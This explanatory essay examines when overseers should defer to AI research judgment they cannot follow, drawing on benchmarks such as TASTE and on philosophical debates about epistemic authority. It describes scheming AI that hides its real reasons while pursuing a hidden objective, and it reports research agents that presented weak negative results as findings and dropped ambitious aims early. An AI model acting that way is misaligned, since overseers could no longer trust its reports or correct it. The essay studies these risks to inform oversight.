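# Illegible AI research judgment and when humans should defer to it

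## What illegible research judgment is and why overseers may meet it

Illegible research judgment is skill at telling good research ideas from bad ones, or at interpreting results, on grounds that the people who rely on it cannot follow. The subject matters mainly in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems behave as their developers intend. Alignment researchers already hand parts of their work to AI systems, and a leading proposal is to hand over more as the systems improve, including the parts that require judgment.

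Suppose a team can afford only one of two experiments. The first trains a language model to admit its mistakes, then tests whether it lies less about other matters. The second searches the model's internal activity for a signal that correlates with lying. The team asks an AI system to rank them, and it ranks the training experiment higher, adding three sentences on sample size and cost. The system's rankings over the past year have usually turned out right. But the two experiments need about the same sample size and cost about the same, so those three sentences don't explain the ranking. The team knows the system's track record but has no reason for this ranking that it can examine.

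The case is invented. Most of its parts exist, but it assumes the good record. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) describes small language models trained to predict, before anyone tested either of two ideas, which would score better on a benchmark. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) gave models pairs of AI safety research proposals and compared their choices with those of experienced researchers.

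A verdict is the output of a judgment, such as "this experiment will fail" or "this model is safe". The bare ranking, without the three sentences, is a verdict. The overseer is the person or group who must decide whether to act on a verdict, here the team. Deference means acting on a verdict because of its source, without having checked the grounds for it. A team that works through the question itself and reaches the same ranking has not deferred.

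Research judgment is the ability to tell which questions, methods and conclusions are good before the evidence settles it. Researchers also call it taste, and their definitions vary slightly. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) defines it as judging which experiments are worth running before their outcomes are known. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) also counts choosing what to read. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) includes interpreting results, which seems right for alignment, because the meaning of a finished experiment can stay unclear for years. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) defines it as "an intuitive sense of which ideas might work and which won't". The word "intuitive" implies that this sense may come without an argument, in people as much as in machines.

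Judgment is illegible when a given reader cannot follow its real grounds in the time available, whether or not it is accurate. In *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026), Wood and Rebera, two philosophers who write mainly about military uses of AI, adopt the sociologist Jenna Burrell's point that opacity depends on the user as well as on the system. They call a system opaque in principle if nobody could understand it, and opaque in practice if a particular user lacks the training or the system is too big to go through. Lack of time can also make a system opaque in practice. If a developer retrains a system every few weeks, a competent reviewer may not finish with one version before the next replaces it.

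Expertise does not guarantee legibility either. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical papers, most of them produced by an unreleased model. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a senior mathematician who found one of his favourite problems among them, tried to read the paper and could not understand it. He said that as a journal editor he would have thrown it straight in the bin. He might have understood a better-written version of the same argument in an afternoon.

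### Why the reasons may be missing

A system's grounds can fail to reach the reader for four different reasons, and the opening case is compatible with all of them.

The grounds for a research judgment may never have been put into words. The philosopher Michael Polanyi called such knowledge tacit and said that we can know more than we can tell. His best-known example is that we can recognise a face among a thousand others without being able to say how. A language model trained on many papers and results may likewise have learned patterns in which experiments work that nobody has written down. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) raises the possibility that future alignment arguments could rely on heuristics that a system has learned in this way from vast amounts of data. Such a system will still produce a fluent paragraph of reasons on request,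 whether or not its judgment rests on them.

A judgment can also be illegible when its grounds are written out in full but are too much for the reader to follow. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, who works at the AI developer Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with the help of the company's model Claude. According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, he provided about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify every step of a proof. He said that a printed version would be far too long for any human to check. Unfamiliar concepts can make even a much shorter text too hard to follow, and Bowkis and colleagues think that AI-written safety arguments may come to rest on concepts with no close human counterpart.

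The stated reasons for a verdict may also differ from the reasons that produced it. A similar problem arose in mathematics on 8 September 2026, when OpenAI released a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, as a paper with a computer-checked version in Lean. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge showed four weeks later that the Lean code does not match the paper. Hansen believes that the code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says that its models may have found two distinct proofs. Even so, anyone who studied the paper to learn why the result holds was studying a different argument from the one the computer had accepted.

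A research verdict usually has no such second document to compare with the explanation. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that models comparing two proposals for the same research question focus too much on how well each proposal answers the question. A model with that habit could still explain its verdict in terms of sample size.

Finally, someone may be withholding the reasons. In October 2026 OpenAI announced that a model had proved the existence of Yang-Mills theory, a mathematical framework behind modern physics. The company withheld the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists, who first wanted to be convinced that it was correct, decided what to do with it. The company, not the model, withheld this proof, but an AI system could also conceal its own reasons. Alignment researchers worry most about a system that does so because it covertly and strategically pursues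 a hidden objective, which they call scheming.

From outside, these situations can look the same. The team in the opening case sees a ranking and a short text that fails to explain it, and a system whose grounds are tacit could produce the same three sentences as a system that conceals its grounds. Yet the remedies differ, and some of them do harm in the wrong place:

- More reading time, a machine checker or some teaching in the new concepts helps with an argument that is too long or too strange. It does nothing where no argument exists.
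- Pressing for further reasons when the grounds are tacit invites the system to make some up. The team then has stated reasons that are not the operative ones, and is worse off than before because it believes it has an explanation.
- To find out whether the stated reasons did any work, the team can alter what they mention. If the system cites sample size, the team can double the sample in one plan and see whether the ranking moves.
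- Where a company keeps a document back, the remedy is access. Where a system conceals its aims, even its good record loses some of its force, because such a system might give sound verdicts right up to the point where an unsound one served its purpose.

The causes can also mix. A thousand-page safety argument may turn, on page 600, on a hunch about which evaluation to believe.

### Crisp, fuzzy and hard-to-supervise tasks

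If overseers could always check the answer, missing reasons would matter much less. Alpöge's proof is illegible to every human reader, but the non-profit that develops Lean ran the code through its checker the next day and declared full confidence in it. Whether an overseer of alignment research has a comparable check depends on the kind of task.

Bowkis and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute, following the alignment researcher Jan Leike, place research tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. A crisp task, such as writing the code for an experiment, has a clear criterion of success, and experts reliably agree on whether an answer meets it. A fuzzy task lacks clear criteria, so competent experts may disagree about the output. They often disagree, for example, about what a paper's findings imply. Fuzziness alone need not be a problem for an overseer. People can reliably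 tell whether a photograph shows a bus, even though hardly anyone could specify the criteria they use.

The problem arises in hard-to-supervise tasks, which are fuzzy tasks on which human judgment of the output is systematically flawed. For example, researchers might deliberately give one model a bad trait in order to study it, and then have to decide how far the experiment bears on whether a different, more capable system is scheming. Adding reviewers helps when their errors are random, because random errors cancel, but it doesn't remove errors that the reviewers share. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted the aether, a medium that was supposed to carry light, and a larger panel of them would have accepted it too. Physicists gave up the idea only after the Michelson-Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity of 1905.

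An unusually large share of alignment research tasks are fuzzy. Researchers can make a model more capable by training it, scoring it on a benchmark and adjusting. To make it safe, they would need to know whether it will misbehave when it has the chance to do serious harm, and they cannot responsibly give it that chance to find out. They use substitutes, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and must judge how well the results predict that behavior.

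Ranking two proposals, as in the opening case, is fuzzy when the choice has to be made. Baig and colleagues had no correct answer to score their models against, so they had to rely on agreement among experienced researchers. Some disagreements were real disputes about whether a technique would work, while others arose because somebody had misread the proposal.

### Where the verdicts arrive

Overseers of alignment research make three kinds of decision in which an AI system's verdict could replace their own. They decide which direction to pursue, from choosing between two experiments to judging whether a whole programme is broad enough. They decide what a result shows, such as whether a model that passed an honesty test is honest or may have recognised the test. They also decide whether a new AI system is safe. This requires a safety assessment, which uses many pieces of evidence to estimate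 how likely the system is to be dangerous. A bad verdict on direction wastes computing time and some months of work, while a bad verdict on safety can put a dangerous system into use before anyone discovers the mistake.

In 2026, humans still largely chose the direction of research. Kanke cites a risk assessment of AI agents inside four frontier laboratories by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. It found no evidence that any of the laboratories relied on these agents to set research agendas or make budget decisions. But researchers have begun to delegate lower-level choices. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents propose training methods and data to counter ten known alignment failures, including deception and sycophancy.

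This kind of work looks crisp because benchmarks score the outcome, but it involves many small judgments. When an agent searches another model for bad behaviour, it decides which behaviours to look for, how to build the test environment, how to read an ambiguous transcript and what to put in the report. Bowkis and colleagues point out that these choices feed into larger judgments, such as whether the experiment was valid. An overseer who accepts the report defers to the agent on every one of these choices, perhaps without noticing.

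The same paper predicts that agents will later propose new research directions and metrics and also assemble the safety assessments, while humans review the output much as a funding body reviews the results of a grant. These reviewers will have little time per page. Legibility depends on how much time a reader has, so a large volume of AI-written research can make judgment illegible even if reviewers could have followed it with more time.

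### The "alien science" warning

In April 2026, Anthropic reported on an experiment in which nine copies of Claude proposed and tested their own methods for an alignment problem. It warned that, over time, the ideas of such systems could become much harder to verify, or corrupted in ways that people would struggle to catch, which could lead to an "alien science". "For now", Anthropic wrote, "we're still able to interpret what the AARs [automated researchers] have done and why".

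*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the technical account of the experiment by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, gives the evidence for that reassurance. The agents' methods relied on familiar material such as consistency checks, probability theory and signals from inside the model, and the researchers could understand and verify a method in far less time than they would have needed to invent it. They called a few of the ideas alien. One of these scores each training example by how well its label fits the way the model internally groups similar examples, then trains only on the better-fitting half. Few people might have thought of it, but it can be explained in a sentence, so "alien" here means original rather than illegible.

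The reassurance also covers only finished methods, whose code a person can read. It doesn't extend to why an agent tried one idea before another, which is where research judgment lies. Wen and colleagues expect hard-to-verify ideas to emerge eventually if developers reward automated researchers for outcomes alone, and they suggest training the systems for legibility as well. This is a forecast by people who build such systems, and their experiment contains no example of such an idea. The unreadable mathematics of the following autumn makes the forecast easier to believe, although much of that mathematics came with a machine-checkable proof, which a judgment about a research direction does not have.

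Alignment research has few settled cases of deference, so much of the evidence has to come from other fields and from stand-ins. Chess engines have outplayed the best humans for many years, and they are meant to show whether a person still adds anything alongside a system with better judgment. Prediction rules are formulas that estimate risks, such as a patient's risk of illness or a defendant's risk of reoffending. They are meant to show what happens when people are allowed to override a formula's verdict, and how often they are right to. Weak-to-strong supervision, the problem Anthropic's agents were working on, trains a more capable model on labels from a less capable one. It is meant to show whether a system can learn good judgment from supervisors who have less of it.

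## How good AI research judgment is now, and how it is measured

The invented team had a year of past rankings, but researchers studying a real system usually have to build a test of its research judgment. They can score the test in two ways. They can ask experienced people which of two ideas is better and count how often the system agrees, or they can collect ideas that somebody has already tried and count how often the system picks the one that worked. The choice matters because models have trailed experts on the first kind of test, while a specially trained model has beaten experts on the second.

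### How TASTE works

Baig and colleagues published TASTE in August 2026 and describe it as the first benchmark of how well language models evaluate AI safety research. They began with 93 proposals that professional researchers had written for Anthropic's Fellows Program, a four-month research fellowship. They had Claude Opus 4.6 infer questions that might have prompted these proposals, such as how to anticipate attacks that nobody has designed a test for. The same model then drafted 80 short proposals for each of 45 questions. Several rounds of largely automated selection and rewriting reduced each set to three, so the people in this study judged only model-written work.

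Ten researchers from MATS, a fellowship for AI safety researchers, and Constellation, an independent research centre, judged the proposals. They had between six months and four years of experience. Four of them read each set of three proposals and gave every proposal an overall score, from 1 for a typical language-model idea to 5 for one worthy of a full-time researcher. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs, spending about an hour on every fifteen proposals, and revised their scores.

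Before those conversations, the researchers' judgments matched those of colleagues in the other discussion pair 53% of the time, barely above chance. Afterward, judgments held with "strong" confidence matched 68% of the time. Averaging two partners' first scores brought no such gain, so discussion did more than cancel out noise. A model attributed 17% of the recorded disagreements to misreadings, 23% to different expectations about what would work, and 21% to different weightings of importance, tractability and novelty.

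To get clear-cut test items, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals that one strongly confident researcher had scored at least two points apart after discussion, and they used no proposal in more than ten pairs. That left 92 pairs drawn from 50 proposals. They estimate that other researchers agree with the confident researcher's ranking on 77% of these pairs. Most pairs join proposals written for different questions, and often no other researcher had scored both, so the estimate partly relies on comparing one researcher's score for the first proposal with another's score for the second. On the 50 pairs where a single other researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

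### How the models did

The team ran 19 models, most of them at their highest reasoning settings, and showed them each pair in both orders. Guessing would score 50%. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, did best with 60%. Claude Opus 5, the newest model in the test, scored 51%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 48%. Because there were so few pairs, each score has a margin of error of about ten points either way, so Fable 5 is only narrowly above chance and the scores are too imprecise to rank the models.

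The gap between 60% and 77% is harder to explain by chance, but it overstates the advantage of a researcher working alone, because the 77% comes from people who had discussed the proposals with a partner. Before discussion, strongly confident judgments with the same two-point gap matched other researchers' scores only 59% of the time on proposals from different questions. The models had no partner, but they could reason at length before answering. Fable 5 rose from 48% to 60% when it reasoned for longer.

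Fable 5's average also combines two very different results. When it could see the questions, it agreed with the label on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, but on only 31% of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question, well below chance. The likely cause is the tendency, mentioned earlier, to favor whichever proposal answers the question better, even though the instructions said not to. With the question hidden, agreement on these 18 pairs rose to 47%.

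The headline scores also depend on how the task is worded. Baig and colleagues asked each model to predict how a particular researcher had scored the proposals, and told it to ignore its own taste. When they asked for the model's own judgment instead, Opus 5 rose from 51% to 62%, while the smaller Sonnet 5 fell from 52% to 46%. Some of this change is probably noise, but the 51% is not enough to conclude that Opus 5 has no research judgment.

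### What agreement with experts can't measure

TASTE scores models by whether they agree with the researchers' preferences, so a model with better judgment than the researchers would be marked wrong on every pair where it correctly disagreed with them.

Suppose each researcher picks the truly better proposal 87% of the time and their mistakes are independent. Two researchers will then agree on about 77% of pairs (0.87² + 0.13²), which is the level TASTE found. A judge who never made a mistake would score 87%, because 13% of the labels are wrong. Suppose instead that researchers tend to make the same mistakes and that 30% of the labels are wrong. A perfect judge would then score 70%, below the 77% rate at which researchers agree with each other, and a model could score higher than 70% only by copying some of their mistakes. We can't tell from the scores alone which situation holds.

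The worry is worth taking seriously here. On 16 of the 92 pairs, most of the comparisons with outside researchers went against the label, and a model that sided with the outsiders got no credit. One researcher supplied 38 of the labels and another 27, so the test depends heavily on the taste of two people.

The models may also differ from the researchers in what they value. The team asked models separately which proposal in each pair was more important and which was more novel. Fable 5's preferences correlated strongly with its importance judgments (0.75) and barely with its novelty judgments (0.12). The researchers' labels correlated more with Fable 5's novelty judgments (0.36) than with its importance judgments (0.23). This mismatch lowers Fable 5's TASTE score, whatever the cause. Fable 5 may be a poor judge of importance, or it may simply care more about importance than the researchers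 did, which is a defensible way to spend a safety budget.

Agreement is still worth measuring. If a model cannot tell the proposals researchers find strong from those they find weak, nobody has a reason to trust its choices. The alternative is to find out which proposals are really better by carrying out 50 projects of about four months each, and even then people might disagree about which had done more for safety.

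### Tests scored by what happened

Other tests use experiments that have already been run. An early example is BrainBench (2024), in which Luo and colleagues took the abstracts of published neuroscience papers and had a language model change the reported results but not the background or method. The task was to tell the original from the altered version, and they reported that language models did this better than human experts. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, call the task easy because even a small fine-tuned model gets more than 80% right. The task also differs from a research decision, because someone choosing between two experiments doesn't have an abstract that contains the true result.

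Their own test comes closer. They collected pairs of competing methods from AI conference papers, such as two ways of getting a model to ignore its safety training, and removed the results from the descriptions. The model had to pick the winner, which was the method that did better on most of the paper's benchmarks. At least one method in each of the 1,585 test pairs appeared after June 2024, when the training data of their base model, GPT-4.1, ended. A pair counted as correct only if the model picked the winner in both orders.

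Without special training, GPT-4.1 got about 52% right, and OpenAI's o3, a model built for reasoning, did little better. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose to 77% after the team trained it on 6,000 earlier pairs with known winners and gave it a tool that searched for older papers on related ideas. The weaker GPT-3.5, trained on the same pairs, reached only 54%, which suggests that the data contains no simple pattern that any model could learn.

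To compare the system with humans, Wen and colleagues recruited 25 researchers in natural language processing (the branch of AI that deals with text) and gave them 45 pairs from their own areas. Five researchers judged each pair, and each spent about nine minutes on it. Their majority vote was right on 48.9% of the pairs, while the trained system was right on 64.4%.

The researchers got 22 of the 45 pairs right, and the system got 29. When Wen and colleagues counted only the best-performing researcher on each topic, the human score rose to 27, two pairs behind the system. Choosing these researchers after seeing the results favored the humans, as did holding the system to the stricter rule about order. But with 45 pairs, a score has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way. The result is good evidence that the system did better than a typical panel, but weak evidence that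 it did better than the best researchers.

Papers usually report that their new method beats older ones, so a model could do well by picking the newer idea. Wen and colleagues checked for this and found that accuracy hardly depended on whether the newer idea had won. Adding the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas did not mislead the system. They also tested 289 possible shortcuts that a language model had suggested. For 34 of them, accuracy fell below 62% on the pairs where the shortcut would give the wrong answer. They say they cannot rule out some reliance on irrelevant features. On 33 comparisons between unpublished ideas and existing methods, which no model could have read about, the system was right 63.6% of the time.

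*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* reports similar results for a much smaller model. After training on about 10,000 pairs from public leaderboards, the model picked the winner in 77.1% of test pairs, against 61.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5, under the same rule about order. However, the test ideas came from the same years as the training ideas, so the model was not predicting the results of newer research. On newer comparisons from other fields, such as speech synthesis and predicting the properties of molecules, it scored 45.7%, about the same as GPT-5. Random guessing would score 25% under this rule, so some of the model's skill carried over.

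Outcome tests avoid the main problem with TASTE, because a model can score above the experts when it is right and they are wrong. But they only test whether the model can predict which method will score higher on a benchmark. It can do this without judging whether the benchmark measures anything worth knowing, which is the difficult part of much alignment research.

### Judgment during a project

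TASTE and the outcome tests measure choices between two ideas that somebody else has written down. Researchers also need judgment while they work, when nobody has listed the options. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of judgment with the research questions behind two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and further computing credits to produce a paper good enough for a top conference. The researchers who wrote the original paper then graded the agent's paper as reviewers.

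The agents completed all the engineering without human help. The authors rejected both papers, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had started with ideas close to those the authors had pursued, but abandoned them after tests on small or artificial datasets, then presented the weak negative results as findings. They gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

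The agents had to send their drafts to AI reviewers, which identified many of the faults that the human authors later found. The reviewers gave reasons in plain language for changing course, but the agents mostly added caveats to their findings and left the study's design alone.

Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI system had written the work. They might also have preferred their own way of answering the question, so this test shares some of TASTE's weakness. Kirgis and colleagues defend the unblinded grading by arguing that blind review is inconsistent. When NeurIPS had two committees assess the same papers, about half of the papers accepted by one committee would have been rejected by the other. The more concrete complaints, such as datasets too small to support a conclusion, depend less on taste. When the team repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and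 OpenAI's agent software, nearly all the same failures appeared.

Results on smaller decisions are more mixed. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) compares next steps chosen by models and by people. The company went through records of its researchers working with Claude on open-ended problems, such as a training run that kept crashing. It found 129 moments at which the researcher had taken a detour, gave various models only the work up to that point, and asked each for a next step. Another copy of Claude, which was shown how the session ended, compared each suggestion with what the researcher actually did. It rated Opus 4.5's suggestion better in 51% of cases and the later Mythos Preview's better in 64%.

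Anthropic had deliberately chosen moments when the human could have done better, and it says that the comparison is not like-for-like. It reports in a footnote that for 127 other moments, when the researcher's next move was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. A researcher in the middle of a problem doesn't know which kind of moment it is, so they can't use these figures to decide whether to take the model's advice. The judge also saw only the results of the human's step, because nobody had carried out the model's suggestion.

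### Whether judgment has outrun explanation

AI systems have most clearly shown better judgment than experts in predicting which language-processing method will do better on benchmarks. Anthropic's automated researchers also beat two human researchers on a benchmarked problem in April 2026, but they did so by running experiments for a combined 800 hours, so the result doesn't show that they knew beforehand what would work. Models released up to July 2026 fell short of researchers at choosing safety proposals and running an open-ended project, at least in the researchers' own opinion.

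The benchmark predictions are also the best evidence of judgment without reasons. When Wen and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on the bare results, it reached 77%. When they trained it to write out its reasoning before choosing, it reached only 48%. The second version may simply have learned from bad explanations, so the gap doesn't prove that the first version knew something it could not express. GPT-4.1 wrote those explanations itself when it was close to guessing, and the team suspects that much of the reasoning was unsound.

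The small models in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* offer a better comparison, because their developers rewarded them for correct answers and let them find their own reasoning. One stopped writing reasoning partway through training. When its developers penalised short answers, it repeated the same three or four sentences before each verdict. This kind of training still produced 72.7% accuracy. Another model often wrote that an idea was better because it was "more recent", although the descriptions contained no dates. It scored 71.4%, as did a third model that wrote coherent reasons. Trusting the third model more because of its explanations would not have improved a reader's accuracy.

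That shows that good verdicts can come with bad reasons or none, but not that good reasons were impossible to give, since a model may be able to explain more than its training encouraged it to. One test would be to give experts the system's best explanations and see whether they then pick the winner as often as the system does. If they still did worse, the explanations would have failed to convey part of its judgment. The experts in Wen and colleagues' study had no such explanations. The team calls its system a black box and says people can use it for little beyond deciding which ideas to try first.

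## What a record of being right can justify

The team with money for only one of two experiments can't use the system's explanations to choose, but it has a year of the system's rankings, most of which turned out right. Philosophers have long asked whether a record like that justifies acting on a human expert's next judgment, and they had argued over most of the possible answers before anyone asked the question about AI systems.

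### Why a better judge might replace your own reasons

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz gave an influential argument for complete deference in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). Suppose you must decide whether to sell some shares, and all you know about your adviser is that she makes such decisions better than you do. Raz argued that you would do better to simply follow her advice than to form your own view and give hers extra weight. If you weighed the two views, yours would sometimes still win, and each time you would be backing the less reliable judge.

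Suppose, for illustration, that an adviser is right on 90% of yes-or-no questions, an overseer is right on 70%, and their mistakes are independent. Out of 100 questions, we should expect both to be right on 63, both to be wrong on 3, only the adviser to be right on 27, and only the overseer to be right on 7. The adviser is therefore right in 79% of their 34 disagreements. An overseer who always follows the adviser gets 90 questions right, while one who keeps their own answer in a fifth of the disagreements, chosen more or less at random, gets 86.

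If anything, Raz understates how often an overseer is wrong when contradicting the adviser. *Experts and Peer Disagreement* (Lackey, 2018) quotes a passage in which he says that contradicting the adviser leaves a person's rate of mistakes unchanged. In this example, the overseer's rate rises from 30% to 79%, because a better judge's disagreement is evidence that the overseer is wrong.

People find complete deference hard even in a task as simple as predicting a flashing light. Lackey describes experiments in which a green light flashes 75% of the time and a red one otherwise, and subjects predict the next flash. Rats always choose green and are right 75% of the time. Humans choose green about 75% of the time, as if they could tell when red was due. If the flashes follow no pattern, they are right only about 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²).

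The philosopher Linda Zagzebski extended Raz's argument from action to belief. *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics* (Zagzebski 2014) argues that if you carefully judge that someone is more likely than you to get the truth, that person's belief should replace your other reasons on the matter, not be added to them. Philosophers call this pre-emption. You remember your own reasons but stop using them, much as a driver who stops at a red light because the law requires it doesn't weigh the law against being late. The authority need not be a person or give reasons. According to Baril's review of Zagzebski's 2012 book, *Epistemic Authority*, even thermometers and GPS systems qualify. An AI system with illegible judgment could therefore qualify too, if its record were good enough.

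A second argument for replacement is that people who add their own reasons to an authority's verdict may count those reasons twice. Grundmann's *Preemptive Authority* describes a pupil who learns that, according to Einstein, two events need not be simultaneous or non-simultaneous in any absolute sense. All her everyday experience conflicts with this, but Einstein had that experience too and took it into account in reaching his view. If she now adds it to his verdict, she counts it twice and moves away from the better answer. Similarly, if the team marks down the system's ranking because one experiment has a small sample, and the system has already allowed for the sample size, the team's adjustment could make the ranking worse.

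### Treating the verdict as evidence

Lackey rejects replacement and holds that an expert's testimony is always one piece of evidence to weigh with the rest. One of her objections is that even if Raz's argument succeeds, it doesn't require pre-emption. Someone could weigh all their own reasons against the expert's word and find that the expert's word outweighs them every time. They would give the same answers as someone who had set those reasons aside, and would be right just as often.

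She also denies that always following the expert is the best policy. It would be better to follow the expert except when you know the expert is wrong. In the example, the overseer alone is right on 7 questions. Suppose that on 2 of these the overseer has found a definite mistake, such as the adviser taking a half-empty dataset to be complete. An overseer who departs from the adviser only on these 2 gets 92 right instead of 90. This objection doesn't apply to Raz's argument, because he assumed that no other relevant information was available. That assumption suits a person who knows nothing about shares, but an overseer of research usually knows something about the research.

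It is hard to distinguish knowing that the expert is wrong from merely feeling sure of it, and people who override prediction rules often make the predictions less accurate. Zagzebski considers a physician who tells you to take 4,000 pills an hour for the rest of your life, and says that you may stop regarding the physician as an authority. Lackey replies that you can see that the advice is absurd only by comparing it with what you already know, which is the weighing that pre-emption was supposed to rule out.

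Grundmann agrees that Zagzebski can't hold both views, but draws the opposite conclusion. If you set your reasons aside because an expert has better ones, you can't then use those same reasons to discredit the expert, however compelling they seem. A student in a first logic course may be certain that an argument is invalid when the instructor, who has no time to explain, says it is valid. The student should accept the verdict even though it seems outrageous. Most nineteenth-century physicists would have found it just as outrageous to hear that there was no aether. A system with better judgment than ours will sometimes contradict us when we are sure, so an overseer who rejected every verdict that sounded absurd would lose some of the most valuable ones.

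Grundmann's version of replacement still leaves overseers considerable room to use their own reasons. It applies only if there is no reason to think that the layperson has relevant evidence the expert lacks, that the expert is relying on considerations from outside the field, or that the same evidence allows several equally rational answers. He expects these conditions to hold in most ordinary cases, but in alignment research they will often fail. An overseer may know things about the laboratory that nobody has told the system. Some of the disagreements among the researchers in TASTE also came from how they weighted importance, tractability and novelty, and it is doubtful that only one weighting is rational.

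Grundmann also divides fields by method rather than subject. An astrophysicist can predict a comet's return far better than a layperson can, but is no better at seeing that it has appeared. By the same reasoning, a system may be much better than its overseers at predicting an experiment's result but no better at reading a log file that shows the experiment crashed. Wood and Rebera give the example of an opaque security detector that flags someone as a threat. A human who reviews the video and sees that the person is unarmed can correct the detector without knowing how it works.

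### What your own view is worth when you disagree

The two camps now nearly agree on what an overseer should do. Both count evidence that the adviser has not considered, and someone who treats the adviser's verdict as evidence will usually find that it outweighs everything else. The overseer can calculate how strong new evidence must be to outweigh the verdict.

When the adviser and the overseer in the example disagree, the odds are 27 to 7, or about 3.9 to 1, that the adviser is right. To reverse those odds, the overseer needs new evidence that is more than 3.9 times as likely if the overseer is right as if the adviser is. Suppose the team prefers the second experiment and runs a small pilot study that has a three in four chance of identifying the better experiment. If the pilot favors the team's choice, that is 3 to 1 evidence for it, but the adviser is still more likely to be right (27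 to 21, or 56%). If a second, independent pilot gives the same result, the combined evidence is 9 to 1, and the team is now more likely to be right. The team's original hunch doesn't count as new evidence, because the overseer's 70% already accounts for it.

A real overseer and adviser are unlikely to make independent mistakes. For example, they may have read the same misleading papers. If the adviser erred only on questions that the overseer also got wrong, the adviser would be right in every disagreement. If the two never erred on the same question, the adviser would still be right in 75% of disagreements. With these accuracies, the overseer's unaided opinion should be right less often than the adviser's when they disagree, however their mistakes overlap.

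The overseer's opinion is still useful for judging which of the adviser's verdicts to be surer of. If their errors are independent, the adviser is right 95% of the time when the overseer agrees (63 of 66 questions) and 79% of the time when the overseer disagrees. An overseer who had replaced their own view entirely would be 90% confident in every verdict, which is too low where they would have agreed and too high where they would have disagreed. They also couldn't pick out the verdicts that most deserve a check. This is a good reason to weigh the two opinions rather than replace one with the other, even if the overseer ends up following the adviser every time. The benefit shrinks when errors overlap. If the overseer also makes every mistake the adviser makes, the adviser is right on only 87.5% of the questions on which they agree.

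Jäger, another of Zagzebski's critics, thinks in *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015) that replacing one's own reasons with an authority's word is especially hard to defend when one already shares the authority's belief. Someone with good reasons for the belief would have to stop relying on them as soon as an expert agreed. Dormandy, who also criticizes Zagzebski, argues that a person who bases a belief on the authority's word together with all their other reasons can be just as likely to reach the truth as one who uses the authority's word alone.

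An overseer can also suspend judgment. Keren points out in *Zagzebski on Authority and Preemption in the Domain of Belief* that someone deciding whether to sell shares has no such option, because putting off the decision amounts to keeping them. An overseer who believes the adviser only when the two agree will reach a belief on 66 questions out of 100 and be wrong on 3 of them, whereas one who always follows the adviser will be wrong on 10. But the first overseer leaves 34 questions open, including 27 that the adviser got right. On these numbers, suspending judgment is better only if a false belief is more than 3.9 times as bad as a true one is good.

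Zagzebski accepts that you can suspend judgment but replies that the expert can too. In her view, if the expert says the evidence is inconclusive, you should follow the expert in that as well. This reply works only if the expert knows when to suspend judgment. Someone who cares more about avoiding false beliefs than about gaining true ones may also want to suspend judgment more often than the expert does.

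Keren adds that an adviser can be better than you and still be unreliable, if you are bad enough yourself. If Al knows nothing about a subject and would probably get a question wrong, and Sue, a second-year student, is slightly less likely to, it doesn't follow that Al should believe what Sue tells him. AI research judgment is now often like Sue's. Wen and colleagues trained a system that was better than a panel of researchers at choosing which of two ideas to try first. Yet it was wrong on more than a third of the pairs that both judged, so there was little reason to believe any particular verdict. A team that must spend its budget on something can reasonably act on the best guess available, but before it tells anyone that a model is safe, it needs an adviser that is reliable as well as better than the team.

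### When to withhold deference from an AI system

Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, applies this dispute to AI. He thinks that some systems already count as "artificial epistemic authorities", because they are reliably better than their users in some field. But he argues that their outputs should not replace the users' own reasons, because the usual objections to replacement are stronger for machines. A system that is usually right and never explains itself leads users to assume that it has already considered whatever they know. It also doesn't show the hesitation or self-contradiction that reveals when a human expert is beyond their competence. And if a doctor sets aside her own reasons to accept an unexplained diagnosis, she has no other reasons to replace them with.

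Lange proposes that users defer by default to a system with a proven advantage, but withhold or revisit that deference on any of four grounds.

The first ground is domain mismatch, where the question lies outside the field in which the system has been validated. For example, a record of predicting which method will win on a benchmark doesn't show that the system can judge whether the benchmark measures honesty. Domain mismatch will be the most common ground in alignment research, because the easily scored judgments that fill a record are seldom the ones overseers most need.

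Deference should also stop when there are signs of unreliability, such as a systematic bias or a recurring error. For example, Claude Fable 5 did poorly on TASTE pairs whose proposals answered the same question, which is a reason to ignore its verdicts on such pairs while still using it for others.

The third ground is that a comparably reliable authority, human or machine, disagrees. If a system is right 90% of the time, an overseer who is right 70% of the time does not count as such an authority, but a second system with the same 90% record does. When two such systems disagree, either verdict alone does little to settle the question.

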